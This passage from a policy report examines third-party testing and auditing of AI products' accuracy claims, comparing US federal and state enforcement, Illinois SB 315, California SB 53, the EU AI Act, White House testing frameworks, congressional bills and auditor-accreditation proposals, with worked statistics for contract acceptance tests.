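National policy has also changed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its AI investigations and past orders for anything that unduly burdens innovation, according to Mondaq. In December 2025 the agency canceled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The policy warns companies against steering a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, and is not aimed at developers' accuracy claims. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should focus on protecting consumers.

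State attorneys general have become more active, mostly over safety. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports accusations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a suit over harmful advice and addictiveness to children. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) covers a suit over allegedly deceptive safety claims. As reported, none of these suits depends on an advertised accuracy figure. The closest state precedent is Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises.

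On the available evidence, federal enforcement against AI washing shrank between 2024 and the spring of 2026, and the new state suits don't replace it for accuracy claims. Testers have one other option, the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews whether advertisers can support their claims. Fleischaker reports that it has objected to productivity claims based on users' impressions rather than measurements. Its decisions aren't binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them.

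### What buyers can put in a contract

Regulators sometimes win customers the right to cancel a contract. Everything-PR, a public relations site, reports that the FTC's 2024 settlement with Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. A buyer with some bargaining power can do better by writing the remedy into the contract before paying.

Suppose a magazine publisher wants to buy the detector whose developer claims 98 percent accuracy. The contract could include an acceptance test that requires the detector to label at least 387 of 400 of the publisher's own texts correctly before the first payment is due. This test fits the publisher's conditions of use better than any public test. The publisher should also get the right to share the result, so that the next customer can use it.

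Refunds tied to measured performance should allow for chance variation in test scores. If the vendor owes money whenever the score is 97 percent or lower, a detector that really is 98 percent accurate will trigger a refund in about one test in nine. With four tests a year, the vendor would pay in more than one year out of three for a product that works as promised. Requiring a refund only when the detector gets fewer than 387 of 400 items right reduces that to about one year in eight.

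A fairer clause would require a second test on fresh texts after a failure, and a refund only if the detector fails both. An honest vendor would then owe a refund about one time in a thousand, while a detector with 93 percent accuracy would almost always fail both tests. But a detector with 97 percent accuracy would lead to a refund only about one time in ten, so the buyer would usually have to accept a shortfall that small.

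The contract should also require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version running until the buyer has retested. Testing both versions on the same texts makes it much easier to detect a change in accuracy. For example, if version 5 corrects 6 of version 4's mistakes but makes 20 new ones, the score falls from 372 to 358 out of 400. If the versions were equally good, each of those 26 changes would be as likely to be a correction as a new mistake, and a split this uneven would happen only about one time in a hundred. If each version were tested on a different 400 texts, the same drop of 3.5 points could easily be chance. Reusing texts is safe only if the vendor hasn't trained on them, so the contract has to forbid that too.

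Detectors also need retesting when the vendor changes nothing, because new chatbots come out. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets the order as requiring Workado to repeat its tests and update its software every time it makes a claim. The order itself requires only that the evidence be timely and sufficient, but a test from before the latest chatbots would be poor support for a claim to detect their output. For a buyer, retesting every few months and after each major chatbot release seems reasonable.

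Few individuals could negotiate any of this for a $49 subscription, but large buyers can, and smaller customers may benefit if the vendor improves the product for everyone. According to Farid Johnson, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* also urges governments buying AI to favor systems that a third party has evaluated.

### When a pass becomes a badge

A vendor whose detector passes will want to advertise the result, and customers should hear about good results as well as bad ones. But the label "independently tested" could stay on the website for years while the product changes. Customers would then trust the accuracy figure more than an ordinary advertisement, even though it describes a version they can no longer buy.

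Consumer Reports forbids companies to use its ratings in advertisements. This protects its reputation, but it also takes away part of a company's reward for making a product that passes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lets carmakers advertise its awards, but it labels each award with a year and tightens the requirements over time.

AI products change faster than cars, so a year alone isn't enough. A tester could license a badge that shows the version, test date and type of text, and links to the full result. The license would end when the vendor replaces that version, or after perhaps six months if it doesn't. The tester would also need the right to say publicly that a badge has lapsed, and should list the products that failed beside those that passed.

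The badge's wording matters as much as its date. A detector that labels 390 of 400 texts correctly has passed, but its true accuracy could still be 96 percent, so a badge reading "proven 98 percent accurate" would overstate the result. The badge could instead read "Labeled 390 of 400 blog posts and product descriptions correctly, version 4, March 2027," which is less catchy but fully supported by the test.

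## Laws and proposals for mandatory third-party testing

A vendor that expects a poor score can avoid testing by refusing contracts that require it and by not applying for a badge. A law can make testing mandatory. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers.

The effect of such a law depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor can measure performance, for example by running 400 texts through a detector and counting the errors, or check compliance by reading the company's own plan and searching its records to see whether staff followed it. A company with a poor product can pass a compliance audit if its plan doesn't require the product to perform well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment should cover both process and outcomes. Most of the recent laws focus more on process, and when governments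 measure what AI systems can do, they mostly test for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after it passed the state senate 52–5 and the house 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). California and New York already had similar safety laws, but without the yearly audit that SB 315 requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

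From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. These requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

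Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a way to make companies show that their processes work as intended. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model. If a company's plan promises to check whether each new model gives help with weapons before release, the auditor can confirm that staff ran the check and acted on the result, but may never find out how well the check detects such help.

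A developer can make compliance easier by promising less in its plan. The act limits this problem by listing ten topics that every plan must cover. It also requires the company to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a company lowers its own standards.

The terms for the auditor are better than in many voluntary arrangements. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company still picks the auditor and can pick another one next year, as Gujarat's factories could under the old rules. Nobody has to repeat the auditor's work to check it. The company may also restrict note-taking and forbid the auditor from keeping copies,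 which would make it hard to defend a disputed finding.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it fails to get an audit, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the rule starts to apply, so bad publicity will probably deter companies more than the fine will.

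The act also forbids materially false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its own plan. A company could advertise 98 percent accuracy with no evidence and still get a clean audit. The act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the government or their superiors, but it doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor.

### California and New York

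California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies of the same size. They must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, and describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois modeled its law largely on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

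A 2021 New York City ordinance requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75.

These are real measurements, but not of accuracy. A tool that chose applicants at random would get nearly perfect impact ratios but be useless for finding good employees. The law also leaves employers much room to decide that their tool isn't covered. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found audit reports from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many were exempt. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the ordinance as an audit law that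 seems too narrow to change much.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks, and most of the leading ones have signed the July 2025 Code of Practice to do this. Under the Code, qualified outside testers check a model for risks involving weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These tests measure how dangerous a model is rather than how accurate it is. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early for qualified testers and found none.

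The Code also protects testers better than any other measure described here. Developers promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their released models, and not to train on the test inputs or outputs without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or by cutting off access, against evaluators who follow basic rules. A developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These promises apply to evaluators the developer has selected for work on systemic risk, so they don't clearly cover a researcher who measures how often a chatbot answers legal questions correctly.

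Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If a question can't be settled from a developer's documents, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model and its source code. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission appoints the experts, they don't depend on the developer for the work, which is a clear advantage over the Illinois audit. The think tank interface has urged the Commission's AI Office to also accredit evaluators and help pay to develop the market for their services.

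The only requirement directly about accuracy is in the rules for high-risk uses. The developer of a high-risk system must state its accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Some of the products in this report could fall under that rule. A text detector might count as high-risk if sold to catch cheating in exams, but would not if sold to marketers. A legal research tool would count if meant for judges, but not if meant for lawyers. A sepsis alarm would probably qualify as a medical device.

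But in many cases no outsider has to check the stated figure. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) distinguishes internal assessments by the developer from third-party ones. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including those for schools and courts, need only an internal assessment. Medical devices often need approval from a "notified body," usually a private firm that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems.

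### The White House framework and the September accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most powerful AI models. The order calls for a classified process to benchmark the models' hacking abilities and invites developers to give the government access 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

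The White House finalized the voluntary framework on August 3. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its purpose as testing hacking capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date. The government still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

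The order may build on work by CAISI, a center within NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI already tests models before release, by agreement with the developers, for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. These tests independently measure what a model can do in those areas, but they don't show a buyer whether it summarizes contracts correctly.

The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September covers the companies' own controls. Duball calls the arrangement self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House added deadlines in December, but the companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts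 on January 1 could spend a month without an agreed standard to audit against, and will then have to use one the company wrote.

### Three bills in Congress

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, and other groups asked Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards. That month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote that only legislation could extend it to all of them.

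*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing program for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July with bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would have required independent audits, with duties that depended on a developer's size, and set uniform national rules to avoid differing state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

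Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which suggests the voluntary framework may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to private organizations.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. One Republican, Celeste Maloy, supports it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on. Most of its measures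 would take effect only after 18 months, when several new generations of models would already be on sale.

None of the three bills is close to passing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

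All three bills are about the safety of the most advanced models. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to covering ordinary errors, since a student wrongly accused of cheating is a third party in the everyday sense. But a detector like Workado's is far less advanced than the models these bills address.

### Developer safe harbors and licensed verifiers

Some proposals would give developers an incentive to accept testing. The government would license private bodies, often called independent verification organizations, to certify AI systems. A developer whose system passed would get a safe harbor, meaning some protection from lawsuits if the system later caused harm.

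A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would in its original form have had the state's attorney general license third-party verifiers. Certified developers would have had a defense in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature didn't pass the bill that year.

The argument in favor is that companies with poor products avoid voluntary tests, and a safe harbor would give more of them a reason to apply. Suppose certification costs $1 million and the safe harbor would save a certified developer $6 million a year in expected legal costs. A developer with a 60 percent chance of passing would still gain $2.6 million on average by applying (0.6 × 6 − 1). Private verifiers can also update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

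A developer that can choose its verifier has an incentive to pick a lenient one. If a more lenient verifier charges the same fee but passes this developer 95 percent of the time, applying there is worth $4.7 million. To compete, the strict verifier would have to pay the developer $1.1 million to take its test. The incentive grows with the value of the safe harbor. If a lenient verifier certifies a bad product, people injured by that product may lose their compensation. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

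SB 813's main safeguard against lenient verifiers was that the attorney general could revoke a verifier's license, for example if it lost its independence. That helps only if someone discovers the leniency, which in Gujarat took unannounced repeat measurements. Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, a federal regulator would oversee the verifiers, but this safeguard would also depend on how closely the regulator checked their work. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government testers, and the Illinois act does so by offering no safe harbor, since it leaves all existing rights and remedies in place.

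Assigning verifiers at random, as in the clearinghouse proposal, would make the bargain safer by removing the reward for leniency. The legal protection could also be a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could overturn with evidence. For an accuracy claim, the protection should cover only what the verifier tested. If a detector was certified on blog posts, its maker shouldn't have a defense against a student whose exam essay it wrongly flagged.

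### The *Frontier AI Auditing* design

Brundage and colleagues propose a more complete system, in which private auditors would use confidential information to verify leading developers' safety and security claims. Its most original part is a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels," which show how much the auditor had to take on trust.

At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

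The levels fit some accuracy claims better than others. A tester who buys an account and runs 400 texts through a detector takes almost nothing on trust, so a low level would understate the strength of the evidence. The levels would be more useful for a claim such as "we published our only test run," because verifying it depends on whether the company has shown the auditor all of its records.

This proposal also comes closest to covering accuracy among the designs for frontier AI. Its risk categories include harm from a system with "an unreliable performance profile," with examples such as false medical information and buggy code. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. Their findings would expire automatically once the underlying assumptions no longer held, and a badge should likewise expire when the vendor replaces the version tested.

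Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board can fine those firms or bar them from auditing public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its standards. Its inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick some of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors were licensed and knew they might be inspected, which is a good reason not to rely on accreditation alone.

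Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and the board hasn't changed that. The paper would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. It also calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but it is a reason for the supervising body to be independent of these organizations too.

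### How the measures compare

The table shows whether each measure meets the conditions for a trustworthy accuracy test. A dash means the point is unclear from the accord's published terms or, for a bill, from the descriptions by its sponsors and by Hashim and colleagues.

| Measure | Plan fixed in advance | Access rights | Tester's independence | Resistance to gaming | Tester protection | Publication |
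|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly; the developer writes the plan and must publish changes | Strong | No financial ties, but the developer picks | Weak; no test of the model required | For staff who go to the state or their superiors, not for auditors | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 53 | Partly, as in Illinois | None | No outsider required | Weak | For staff only | Developer's own summaries |
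| EU Code and Commission powers | Partly; developers define risk levels beforehand | Strong | Developer picks, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | Fair; no training on outsiders' tests without permission | Strong, for selected evaluators | Developer can usually delay it 30 business days at most |
| White House framework | Secret | Voluntary, 30 days before release | Government testers | Secret tests are hard to train for | – | None so far |
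| September accord | No; standards come after the auditor | – | Developer picks | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR | – | – | Private verifiers under a regulator | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act | Government sets standards | Strong; evaluators work inside the company | Government testers | Fair; tests before internal use as well | – | – |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard process, adjustable scope | Strong | Strong on paper | Strong on paper | Conditional safe harbors | Summary or redacted report |

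The EU has the best combination of measures in force. But neither the EU Code nor the state laws require anyone to register a pass mark before a test or publish the number of runs, though these are among the easiest safeguards to adopt for an accuracy claim.

The Center for Democracy and Technology says a system of outside assessment can also fail by overlooking the most consequential sources of risk or neglecting the harms that affect people most. The White House framework risks both failures because it focuses on hacking. The Illinois act covers a wider range of catastrophes but leaves out everyday harms such as a false accusation of cheating. New York City's hiring law does address an everyday harm, but it measures only one part of it.

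### The case against mandatory testing

Opponents can object first to auditors' fees and delayed releases. The fees are a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers, since even a $5 million audit would cost them at most 1 percent of revenue. Fees would matter far more if lawmakers extended the same kind of audit to small firms, but any company that can afford to advertise an accuracy figure can probably afford a 400-text test.

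The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but can't replace them, because the staff know their systems best. That is true and a good reason not to rely on auditors alone, but it doesn't count against having them as well. The Forum itself says that outsiders can bring independence and a fresh view.

The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. If a law creates demand faster than good auditors can train, careless ones will meet it. Illinois has given the market until 2028 to grow, while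 the companies in the September accord had less than a month's notice of their deadline. The EU Code's exception for developers who can't find an evaluator is reasonable, but it also gives companies an incentive not to look very hard. The shortage affects accuracy tests less, because many universities have people who can draw a sample, label it and calculate a confidence interval.

Another objection to mandatory testing is that the methods may not be reliable enough. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. This objection is strong for catastrophic risks, because an official pass based on a weak test could be worse than no test. It is probably one reason Illinois chose to audit compliance, which an auditor can check with existing methods.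 The objection is much weaker for claims about text detectors or sepsis alarms, where outsiders have produced useful measurements for years.

Secret standards are unfair to developers and hard for the public to trust. The White House has a reasonable case for secrecy in hacking tests, because a published test could help attackers. But that justifies keeping only the test items secret, not the scoring method or the rules for choosing testers.

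Finally, rules can entrench the companies rich enough to follow them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework emerging from the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. A company might support such rules because they are sensible, because it can afford them more easily than its rivals, or both. The usual reply is that the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so start-ups are exempt from them.

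The threshold that protects start-ups also exempts small sellers like Workado. Epic and Thomson Reuters are large enough to be covered, but the act applies only to companies that train frontier models, and selling a sepsis alarm or a legal research tool doesn't require training one. A law meant for accuracy claims would have to cover companies because of what they claim, not their size or computing power. US advertisers already need evidence for their figures, so the new law would only have to require outside testing where errors could do serious harm, such as in hospitals, courts and schools.
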